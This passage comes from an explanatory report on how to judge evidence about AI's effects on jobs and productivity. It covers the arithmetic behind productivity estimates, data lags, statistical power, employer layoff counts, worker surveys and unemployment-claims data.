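| Time saved on the task | 40% | 40% |
| Share of the job | Reports take up a quarter of working hours | 10% |
| Use of AI | Half of the workers use it for reports | 5% |
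| Use of the freed time | 60% goes into other useful work | 3% |

A 40% saving on the task becomes a 3% saving for the employer. Employment could then fall by 3%, fall by less or rise, depending on how much more customers buy when the price drops.

The fourth step is the hardest to observe. Workers may spend the time they save on checking the AI's output, on longer breaks or on work that hardly matters. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for the last kind, which people do only because AI has made them quick. In one check of METR's coding records, tasks that a staff member would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken unaided. An analyst who counts all those hours as savings will greatly overstate the gain.

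METR (2026) illustrates the difficulty with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, she writes four documents and four code changes a day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, so in eight hours she writes four documents and eight code changes. Her old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Her new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. If she divides her time sensibly, the increase in the value of her work lies between the two.

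If AI makes a code change five times as fast, the same kind of calculation can give a gain of 67% for the old workload, 124% for the value and 200% for the new workload. So the choice of definition matters more as AI improves. Studies based on chat records usually measure something close to the gain for the new workload, because the records contain only work that people chose to do once they had AI.

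An analyst who multiplies a speed-up by a task's share of working time needs to know whether that share dates from before or after AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent that makes her four times as fast, and four hours in meetings. The same work would once have taken her 20 hours, so she is 2.5 times as productive. But if coding took up half of her eight-hour day before she had the agent, it now takes one hour instead of four. Her old workload then takes five hours instead of eight, which makes her only 1.6 times as productive.

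Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates how much AI raises research output, starting from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa assumes that coding once took up half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, research output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Research at an AI company also depends on computing power, which faster coding doesn't increase. Kwa accounts for this with another researcher's formula, which lowers the estimate to about 1.8. If AI-written code is also wordier, as it was in METR's first trial, the true increase in code is less than eightfold and both estimates of research output should be lower.

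#### Steps that enlarge the effect

The same arithmetic can also make the effect grow faster than the AI improves. The table shows how much faster a whole job gets when AI makes part of it ten times as fast and does not change the rest.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up tenfold | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

In the first row, better AI hardly helps. Even if the affected half of the job took no time, the whole job would only be twice as fast, because the other half would take just as long. Extending AI to the remaining tasks makes far more difference. Once AI can do every task without supervision, the employer may not need the worker, and an average saving per task is no longer a useful guide. An experiment in which a person works alongside AI can't detect this, because the design keeps the person in the job.

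AI had not generally reached that point by late 2026, though it could already complete some software projects that take people days or weeks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Automatically marked tests can also overstate AI's ability. According to METR's *Notes*, the people who run software projects would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a popular set of automatic tests.

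New tasks could enlarge the effect too. If AI makes it cheap to translate every manual or check every invoice, firms may start doing so, and some of that work will need people. Experiments usually don't measure this because their tasks come from existing jobs.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

The best-known published version of this chain is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, who also led the study of French robots. Acemoglu estimates how much AI will raise American total factor productivity, the amount the economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. He uses Hulten's theorem, under which the gain for the whole economy, for modest changes, is the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

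| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, weighted by wages | 20% | The 2023 exposure ratings |
| Exposed tasks worth handing to AI within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Average from the early writing and customer-support studies |
| Saving in total costs | 14.4% | The 27%, adjusted for labour's share of costs |

The first two factors imply that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks (0.20 × 0.23). Multiplying by the saving in total costs gives

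0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%.

This is the total for ten years. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, warns readers about this. The post calls the first draft's figure of 0.71% plausible as a yearly gain, which would make the total about ten times as large.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He assumes that at most 73% of exposed tasks are easy in this way and that the savings on the rest are a quarter as large. The average saving is then about 80% of the original (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25), and the estimate drops to 0.53%. GDP would rise somewhat more, by about 0.9%, because firms also invest more. Goldman Sachs had forecast a 7% rise in global GDP.

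#### Objections to the inputs

Each of the three main inputs is open to question, and newer models mostly raise them. The 27% saving comes from chatbots of 2023 and earlier, and AI agents now save far more on some programming tasks. But METR's first trial showed that the saving on real work can also be zero or negative, so nobody knows the current average.

The 23% is probably the weakest input. It comes from computer vision, where a firm may have to pay for a system built for one task. One chatbot subscription covers many tasks, so a larger share of them is likely to be worth automating. The 20% is based on GPT-4's ratings of what language models could do in 2023, and some newer models' ratings are much higher.

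Because the inputs are multiplied together, moderate changes to each add up to a large one. The alternative values below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Change to the inputs | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Labour saving of 50% instead of 27% | 1.2% |
| 40% of tasks exposed instead of 20% | 1.3% |
| 60% of exposed tasks worth handing over instead of 23% | 1.7% |
| All three | 6.4% |

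Another published estimate shows how widely results can vary. Tamkin and McCrory, two Anthropic researchers, calculated in 2025 that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of American work, weighted by wages, and that it cut task time by 80%. Using a version of the formula suited to large savings, 0.11 × ln 5, they estimated a productivity gain of around 17%.

METR considers this an overestimate. The 80% comes from specific requests, such as translating a paragraph, but the calculation applies it to everything in the matching O*NET category, such as all of a translator's written work. People bring Claude the requests it handles best. As in METR's second trial, people selected the tasks, but here the selection makes the gain look too large.

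Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI speeds up research itself, because he thought big advances of that kind unlikely within ten years. There is now evidence of such an effect in at least one field, AI research, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the test results are analysed, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. The assessment doesn't show that other kinds of research have sped up as much, but it weakens the case for leaving this effect out.

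AI can raise productivity only slightly and still take work from many people. If a worker costs $100 for a task and AI does it for $95, the employer saves only 5%, but the worker loses the whole task. Acemoglu's productivity estimate of 0.66% would therefore be compatible with many people losing work to AI that is only slightly cheaper than they are.

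## Has enough time passed, and could the study have seen an effect?

Acemoglu based his estimates of labour savings on experiments with chatbots from 2023 and earlier. Employment studies also go out of date, because official records arrive months late, papers take longer still, and people may be using different software by the time newspapers report a result.

### How old are the data?

A headline can appear more than a year after the study's data end. In September 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT published *ИИ пока не изменил рынок труда США* ("AI has not yet changed the US labour market") (Darth Sahara, 2026), which reported that Yale researchers had found no mass displacement of workers. Their analysis covered the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, so the data ended around August 2025. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026),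 published the same month, used data that were a year newer.

| Work | Published | Data end | Months since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish adoption study, current version | March 2026 | December 2024 | 25 |
| iXBT article on the Yale analysis | September 2026 | About August 2025 | 33 |
| Stanford payroll study, latest revision | August 2026 | June 2026 | 43 |
| Fairlie and Wu | September 2026 | August 2026 | 45 |

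Newer data alone can change a figure. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that the shortfall among young workers in the Stanford payroll study was 15% with data to July 2025 and 19% with data to June 2026.

It also matters which AI tools were in use when a study collected its data. Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish workers about chatbots in late 2024, before AI agents, which do multi-step work on their own, were widely used. Two years later, EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the economist Jason Furman had built a system that wrote a 65-page economics paper from a short prompt in about six hours. He judged the paper below the standard of a mid-level journal. He also estimated that about ten people with AI could do much of the analytical work of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had roughly 35 staff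 when he chaired it.

Tools can also change a lot within a single study period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability, in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. The Danish result is therefore good evidence about the chatbots people used at work up to the end of 2024, but weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

### Why effects may take years

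Even a tool that works well may take years to affect employment or pay. Most workers in the Danish study negotiate pay once a year. Someone who started using a chatbot in summer 2023 and negotiates each spring had one chance of a raise before the data ended.

Headcount also falls slowly when firms shrink by not replacing people who leave. Suppose a firm decides that AI lets it manage with 20% fewer staff, and 10% of its staff leave each year. If it hires nobody, it will still have 81% of its staff after two years (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), so the reduction will take slightly longer than that. Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub Copilot shows the early part of this process. Technical hiring fell sharply, but total technical headcount had not measurably changed after a year.

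Reorganising work also takes time, and it can make a useful technology look useless at first. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because measured productivity dips before it rises. In the invented example below, an insurer employs 100 people throughout. In the first year, it takes ten of them off claims to set up AI software and train their colleagues.

| | Claims handled a month | Claims per employee |
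|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 100 |
| Year 1 | 9,000 | 90 |
| Year 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Year 3 | 12,000 | 120 |

A study that ended in year 1 would find that AI had made the firm less productive, and one that ended in year 2 would find no effect. Neither would find any job losses. In year 3 the insurer could handle the old 10,000 claims with 83 people, so it then has to choose between cutting staff and taking on more business.

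Computers followed a similar course. They were already common in American workplaces in 1987, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. The effect on some jobs took even longer. Autor and Thompson describe a decline in accounting clerks that lasted from 1980 to 2018.

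Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of the same early phase in Denmark. About 26% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved fitting AI into the workplace, and 35% involved checking its output or dealing with ethics and compliance. But we can't tell from the comparison with computers how long AI's lag will be. Workers took up chatbots faster than any earlier technology, and many Danish users already reported large time savings, which we wouldn't expect at a firm near the low point of a J-curve.

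Effects can also arrive at different times. Fairlie and Wu point out that firms may cut hiring before they lay anyone off, so new graduates could be affected years before established staff. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. If so, an early study could correctly measure the losses so far and still make the eventual effect on jobs look worse than it will be.

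### Too early until when?

"It is too early to tell" is a reasonable response to a study whose data end in 2024. But people can use it to dismiss any null result, even in ten years, unless they say what should change and by when. The same applies to optimists who expect productivity gains that have yet to appear.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a deadline of this kind in May 2025, when he predicted that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%. A stable labour market in 2026 doesn't refute his prediction, but a stable labour market in mid-2030 would.

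Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, has described how a major effect of AI would show up in the data, but has not been clear about when. According to *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026), she expects a massive change in the mix of jobs people hold and in how long people from highly exposed jobs stay unemployed. She also said that people who keep their jobs tomorrow might still lose them in five years. That is true, but no current labour market data could count against it.

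Researchers can sometimes test for a lag in their own data. If the effects in Denmark were just slow to appear, they should have shown up first among the earliest users. Humlum and Vestergaard looked separately at workers who were already using chatbots in the 2023 survey and found no change in their earnings by the end of 2024. The monthly estimates for users in general didn't begin to drift up or down either. A longer lag is still possible, but anyone who argues for one has to explain why an extra year of use made no visible difference.

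### Starting the clock too early

The opposite mistake is to attribute changes to AI that came before most employers used it. Many researchers compare the months before and after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Humlum and Vestergaard chose that date because public awareness of chatbots rose sharply then and most Danish users started using them within a year.

American firms adopted AI more slowly, according to official statistics. In September 2023, ten months after the release, only 3.7% of them told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The bureau's narrow definition probably missed many employees who used a chatbot on their own initiative. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of American adults were using language models at work by mid-2025.

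This is why the immediate drop in hiring in *You're (not) Hired* is hard to attribute to AI. Some people would start counting from a much later date. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting.

The start date can change the answer a lot. In the invented example below, employment in exposed occupations falls behind employment in other occupations in 2023 because of a slump unrelated to AI, and AI starts to have an effect in 2024. The figures show how far it has fallen behind since the end of 2022, in percentage points.

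| End of | Due to the slump | Due to AI | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| 2024 | −6 | −2 | −8 |
| 2025 | −6 | −7 | −13 |

A researcher who starts in 2022 and attributes the whole gap to AI will report a loss of 13 points, almost twice the true 7. Starting at the end of 2023 gives the right answer here. But if employers had caused the first 6 points by freezing hiring in anticipation of AI, the later start would miss nearly half of AI's effect.

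An early start can also hide an effect. Without the slump, AI's effect in the three years would be 0, −2 and −7 points, an average of −3. A study that reported only the average for "the period since ChatGPT" would understate the latest effect by more than half. Readers should look for separate estimates by month or year, which Humlum and Vestergaard provide.

### How large an effect could the study detect?

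When a study finds no effect, the true effect may be close to zero, or the study may have been too imprecise to detect a larger one. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically lands from the true value by chance, helps to tell these apart.

Suppose a study of employment has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 5.9 points here. If AI had really cut employment by 5.9 points, chance would push about half of all such studies below that line, and they would report no significant effect. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors further from zero:

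(1.96 + 0.84) × 3 = 8.4 points.

The chance of detecting an effect of a given size is called statistical power.

| True loss of employment | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 10% |
| 4 points | 27% |
| 6 points | 52% |
| 8.4 points | 80% |
| 10 points | 92% |

A loss of 4 points would matter a lot to the people affected, but this study would fail to detect it almost three times out of four. Halving the standard error usually requires studying about four times as many people.

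Low power can also exaggerate effects. If the true loss is 4 points, the estimated loss will be significant only when chance pushes it above 5.9 points. Any significant loss will therefore be at least 47% too big. If newspapers cover only the significant results from several small studies, readers will see inflated numbers even if every researcher did the work correctly.

A standard error of 3 points gives a 95% confidence interval that extends about 6 points either side of the estimate. The Danish study is far more precise. An interval of 2% either side of zero implies a standard error of about 1%, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.9%. The size of the survey makes this possible. Changes in earnings differ widely even among similar Danish workers, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. If the 25,000 respondents divided evenly into users and non-users,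 that variation alone would give a standard error of

30 × √(1/12,500 + 1/12,500) ≈ 0.4 points.

For a single occupation with an average number of respondents, about 2,300, the same calculation gives a standard error of 1.3 points. This is one reason the results for separate occupations are much less certain. The actual standard errors are larger than these calculated ones, partly because the groups are unequal and people at the same workplace have related outcomes.

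Humlum and Vestergaard also argue that their method can detect effects because they used it to find that chatbot users changed occupation more often. That is reassuring about the survey, but earnings vary differently from job changes, so the narrow intervals are better evidence that the study could have detected an effect on earnings.

### Graduates in summer 2026

Fairlie and Wu used the Current Population Survey to track unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who have left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. They suggest that 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect on new graduates to be detectable. This gives their null result more weight than one from 2023.

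Unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so a journalist who compared July with March could report a rise that happens every summer. Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, and recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to either group.

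They then added people who said they wanted a job but were not actively looking. This raised the rate by nearly two points, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026.

How large a rise could such a comparison miss? To find out, readers can multiply the standard error of the main estimate by 2.8. As an illustration, suppose a survey reaches 1,000 graduates in the labour force each summer and 7% are unemployed. The standard error for one summer is

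√(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.8 points.

Comparing one summer with the average of four earlier ones raises the standard error to 0.9 points, so the survey has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 2.5 points but only about a 20% chance of detecting a rise of 1 point. Comparing graduates with another group adds that group's sampling error.

A rise of 2.5 points would be very large. In June 2026, unemployment was 5.7% among recent graduates aged 22 to 27 and 4.1% among all workers, a gap of 1.6 points, according to New York Fed figures in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). With a sample like the one in the illustration, "no significant rise" would be evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but not against a moderate decline.

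The choice of earlier years also matters, because AI may already have affected unemployment in some of them. Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the previous four years because there is no agreed date for AI's arrival. Suppose unemployment would have been 6% every summer without AI, and AI raised it to 7% in 2024 and to 8% in both 2025 and 2026. The average for 2022 to 2025 would be 6.75%, so the comparison would show a rise of 1.25 points instead of AI's full effect of 2 points.

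A Census Bureau paper from the same month, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), reports that among graduates whose degree subjects were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

The two studies may not conflict. If the most exposed subjects accounted for a fifth of graduates, a 5-point fall in those graduates' employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only 1 point, which a household survey could easily miss. A graduate who takes a worse-paid job in another sector doesn't count as unemployed either. Fairlie and Wu's results are therefore better evidence of whether graduates in general can find work than of how those in the most exposed fields have fared.

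### The Yale Budget Lab's updates

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has repeated its analysis of the American labour market as new data have arrived. It mainly tracks the share of workers in each occupation, known as the occupational mix. The researchers' Brookings article on their first report, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, explains that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk.

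That first report, in October 2025, found broad stability. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the occupational mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the researchers judged the difference small and said it "predates the widespread introduction of AI in the workforce". An update that Rogelberg covered in February 2026 again found stability, and people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed for longer. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* describes the lab's findings similarly. EconoTimes reports that the analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and that changes in the occupational mix still did not clearly follow AI's arrival.

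The conclusion has therefore held for a year in which AI improved rapidly. These reports are not independent confirmations, because each update includes most of the data from the one before. But repeating the same analysis would probably reveal a sudden, economy-wide change soon after it began, and so far none has appeared.

Smaller changes are harder to see in the occupational mix. Researchers commonly measure change in the mix by adding up the changes in every occupation's share, ignoring plus and minus signs, and dividing by two. If three occupations go from 30%, 30% and 40% of workers to 27%, 31% and 42%, the mix has changed by (3 + 1 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3 percentage points. Suppose young people in exposed occupations make up 5% of all workers, and AI pushes a fifth of them into other occupations. The measure would rise by at most 1 point (0.05 × 0.20), which could easily go unnoticed among changes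 with other causes. The Yale results are therefore compatible with the decline in young people's hiring in the Stanford data.

Gimbel told Rogelberg that the next big test would be a recession, which would give employers stronger reasons to adopt AI on a large scale. A recession would also make AI's effect harder to isolate, because employers cut jobs in recessions anyway.

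## Who says that AI was the cause?

Some headline numbers have no comparison group. They come from adding up reports by employers who say they cut jobs because of AI, or by workers who say they lost jobs to it. These counts come out quickly and are easy to understand. But every report includes a judgement about what would have happened without AI, and the person giving it may not know or may have a reason to give a misleading answer.

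### How a layoff gets the AI label

The best-known count of layoffs attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. According to HR Dive, its researchers track layoffs through sources such as public statements and government filings. They record the reason the employer gives, and have had a separate category for AI since 2023.

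In two cases from July 2026, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) labelled job cuts according to what the employer said, and nobody checked whether software now does the work. Visa announced a 7% reduction and said AI would reshape work as part of an efficiency drive, so the report counted those cuts as AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in New York, cut 12 nursing jobs after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing its members, but hospital leaders called this misleading, and the report filed the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

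In November 2026 employers cited AI for 20,992 job cuts, up from 1,265 in October, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). AI's ability to replace workers can't have grown 17-fold in a month. A few large announcements can move the total this much, and some describe plans that will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, gave AI as one reason for planning to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by the end of the decade. CME Group (2026) cautions that the count doesn't separate near-term layoffs from later ones.

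*Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts announced job cuts at 692,510 for the first 11 months of 2026. Employers cited AI for 142,393 of them, or 21%, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). That 21% is a share of announced cuts, and employers never announce most layoffs. Official statistics for 2025 showed about 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in a typical month, and about 5 million separations including people who quit or retired.

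| Monthly average, January–November 2026 | Number | Share of 1.7 million layoffs | Share of 5 million separations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 63,000 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Announced cuts labelled as AI | 12,900 | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The 0.8% isn't an estimate of AI's share of layoffs either, because nobody recorded a reason for the other 96%. If AI caused 21% of those too, it would account for about 360,000 layoffs a month instead of 12,900. But there is no reason to think companies large enough to announce layoffs are typical.

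Announced cuts also can't be compared with the monthly jobs figure, which is the net result of millions of people starting and leaving jobs. In November, that figure was a net loss of 6,000 jobs, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

### Why employers might exaggerate or hide AI's role

Andy Challenger, the company's chief revenue officer, says that naming AI can win over investors but put off current and future employees. Employers therefore have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role, and the balance between those reasons can change.

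It seems to have changed in 2025. HR Dive's figures cover the first half of the year, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) gives the full-year total for AI. Subtracting the first-half figure from that total gives the figure for the second half.

| Reason recorded | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technological update | about 20,000 | a few hundred |
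| AI | 75 | about 54,800 |

In the first half, Challenger suspected that some AI cuts were hidden under "technological update". In the second half, that label almost disappeared and the number of cuts attributed to AI rose sharply. Some of the increase may be real, since the AI total ended up much larger than the old category had been. But the AI column grew more than 700-fold in six months. That is much more likely to reflect a change in what companies were willing to say, along with some very large announcements, than a 700-fold increase in AI's effect on jobs.

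Most of the evidence that employers exaggerate AI's role in layoffs is evidence that they have a motive to. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* mentions the shoemaker Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a shift to AI. This suggests that investors reward companies for associating themselves with AI, but not that any company lied about a layoff. A company can also mislead without lying. If it cuts staff to pay for data centres, it can truthfully cite AI as the reason even though no AI does the work of the people it laid off.

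The best evidence that employers understate AI's role comes from New York. American law requires larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. Since March 2025, New York has asked on its notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in about a year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

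Suppose AI or automation had contributed to 2% of New York's mass layoffs and every company had answered honestly. The chance that none of 160 companies would tick the box would be 0.98^160, or about 4%. At 5%, it would be less than one in 3,000. So either AI played a part in very few of these layoffs, or companies that could have ticked the box chose not to. The second explanation is plausible because employers nationally cited AI for tens of thousands of cuts over roughly the same period. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Companies may also give investors a different explanation from the one they give a state labour department.

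A California law signed on 30 September 2026 will require employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Challenger expects rules like this to make companies more careful about what they announce, so the number of job cuts attributed to AI could fall around July 2027, when the law takes effect. Such a fall would not be evidence that AI had stopped replacing people.

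None of these counts includes jobs that employers decided not to fill. If a firm used to hire 50 graduates a year and now hires 30, it has nothing to announce and no notice to file.

### What executives report and what they expect

Researchers can use surveys to ask executives about hiring as well as layoffs, and executives have less reason to impress investors when their answers are confidential. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent example in *Firm Data on AI*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, mostly through panels that central banks run. They asked how AI had affected employment at the executive's own firm over the past three years, and what effect the executive expected over the next three.

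| Average effect on the firm's employment | Past three years | Next three years (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.09% | −1.2% |
| Britain | −0.14% | −1.4% |
| All four countries | about 0 | −0.7% |

More than 90% of bosses reported no effect on jobs so far. Yotzov and colleagues calculate that the expected 0.7% fall is equivalent to about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. A newspaper could accurately run either "Bosses say AI will cut 1.75 million jobs", which is a forecast, or "Nine in ten bosses say AI has not affected jobs", which describes what has happened so far.

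The averages are less exact than they look because executives chose from five answers, which the researchers then converted to numbers. They counted a small fall as 2.5% and a large one (more than 5%) as 7.5%. About 8% of executives expected a large fall. If those executives expected a 15% fall, the average expected fall would be 1.3% instead of 0.7%.

Yotzov and colleagues show that executives on these panels have predicted their firms' sales and employment a year ahead quite accurately. That is a good reason to take their plans seriously, but it doesn't test their answers about AI. In 2028 a firm will know how many people it employs, but not how many it would have employed without AI. Expectations can also change quickly. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.8%, and less than a year later they expected a reduction of 1.4%. American employees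 who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

In the survey, British firms that expected a fall said around two-thirds of it would come from hiring fewer people. If they are right, counts of layoffs will miss most of the effect. The survey covers only existing firms, so it leaves out any jobs that AI creates at new ones.

### When 3% of workers say they lost a job to AI

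Workers have less reason than employers to protect a company's image, but they often know less about why a job ended. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling company YouGov survey 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. His *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* reports that about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% reported a promotion or advancement related to AI.

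Three per cent of 1,250 is about 38 people. Sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 4%, but wrong answers are a bigger problem. When an event is rare, most respondents haven't experienced it, and if even a small share of them report it by mistake, the false reports can outnumber the true ones.

Suppose the true rate is 1%. Then 12 or 13 of the 1,250 people really lost a job to AI. If 2% of the other 1,237 say yes by mistake, because they clicked carelessly or blamed AI for an ordinary layoff, that adds about 25 people. The survey then shows

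0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298, or about 3%.

Two-thirds of the people who said yes would be wrong. A larger sample would not help, because the number of wrong answers would grow with it. Some people may also wrongly say no, since an employer may never tell workers that AI played a part. All three combinations below produce the same headline.

| True rate | Share of real cases who say yes | Share of others who say yes | Survey result |
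|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 2% | 3% |
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.5% | 3% |

The survey is therefore good evidence against very large losses among people who now have jobs, but it can't distinguish 1% from 5%. That difference matters when someone scales up the result, because 3% of roughly 160 million employed Americans is nearly 5 million people, more than 20 times the 214,218 job cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas has linked to AI since 2023. To find out how common false answers are, a researcher could ask the same people about an event that almost none of them could have experienced, or ask those who report losing a job to AI which job it was and how they know AI was the reason.

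Dixon points out that everyone in the sample had a job. Unemployment was 4.1% when the survey began, so even if one in ten unemployed people had lost a job to AI, including the unemployed would raise the overall rate only from 3% to about 3.3%. That estimate would still leave out people who had given up looking for work.

In early 2026, Gallup asked people who were out of work because of a layoff to describe the main reason for it in their own words, and only 1% cited AI. An open question makes careless false answers less likely, but the answers depend even more on what workers know. In the same poll, 15% cited restructuring or downsizing and 3% the elimination of their role, according to Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*. A decision about AI could have led to either.

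Workers are even less able to explain why nobody hired them. A graduate who sends out 100 applications doesn't know which employers had fewer openings because of AI, and she never sees the vacancies they decided not to advertise. People can misjudge even what they experience directly, as the developers in METR's study did when they thought AI had made them faster. Workers told Hartley and colleagues that they had a 20% chance of losing their job to AI, which is even weaker evidence because it is a guess about the future.

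### Records that don't ask for a reason

Claims for unemployment benefits avoid the problem of attribution, because claimants don't have to say whether AI caused their job loss. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) started with the occupation each claimant picked from a list. They gave each occupation an exposure score, using both the 2023 ratings and a measure based on Claude use, and classed the top quarter of scores as high exposure.

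Researchers found no surge in California unemployment claims from occupations highly exposed to AI between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. These occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8% in 2017–2019, but the researchers found no statistically significant increase in the share. The latest update, in California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), puts claims from these occupations at a monthly rate of about 49,800 in October 2026, down slightly and within the normal range.

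Some groups fared worse. Monthly unemployment claims from people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed jobs rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area. The 2023 peak probably had more to do with the technology slump than with AI, and in the Bay Area the average exposure of claimants had begun rising months before ChatGPT came out. Hyman and colleagues find that the end of the pandemic boom less easily explains why claims stayed high into 2026. But the number of claims could also rise if more graduates worked in exposed occupations, even if each worker's chance of losing a job stayed the same.

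To test whether claims would reveal layoffs caused by AI, the team picked six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs. Claims from their former staff jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly among people from highly exposed jobs, and about 58% of those affected filed within ten weeks. The records can therefore pick up a large layoff at a known employer, but the test doesn't show that AI caused any of the six. The team chose them partly because of what the companies and the press had said about the cause, which is the kind of attribution the records were supposed to avoid.

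A spike at one company is also much easier to see than a gradual change across a state. California accounts for about 20% of announced cuts. If it has the same share of cuts labelled as AI, that is about 2,600 a month. If 58% of the people affected file, they add about 1,500 claims, or 3% of the 49,800 claims from highly exposed workers in an ordinary month. An increase that small could be lost in normal fluctuations, so the flat total in California is consistent with the layoff announcements, but it is evidence against job losses many times larger.

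Benefit records also leave out many people who are out of work. Fortune reports that nearly 75% of unemployed Americans did not apply for benefits in 2022. Self-employed people generally don't qualify, and neither do many first-time jobseekers, so the records can't show a hiring freeze. To link a fall in jobs to AI, researchers would need to know which firms had adopted it, what work they used it for, whom they dismissed and how many fewer people they hired.

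## Which version is it, and who supplied the data?

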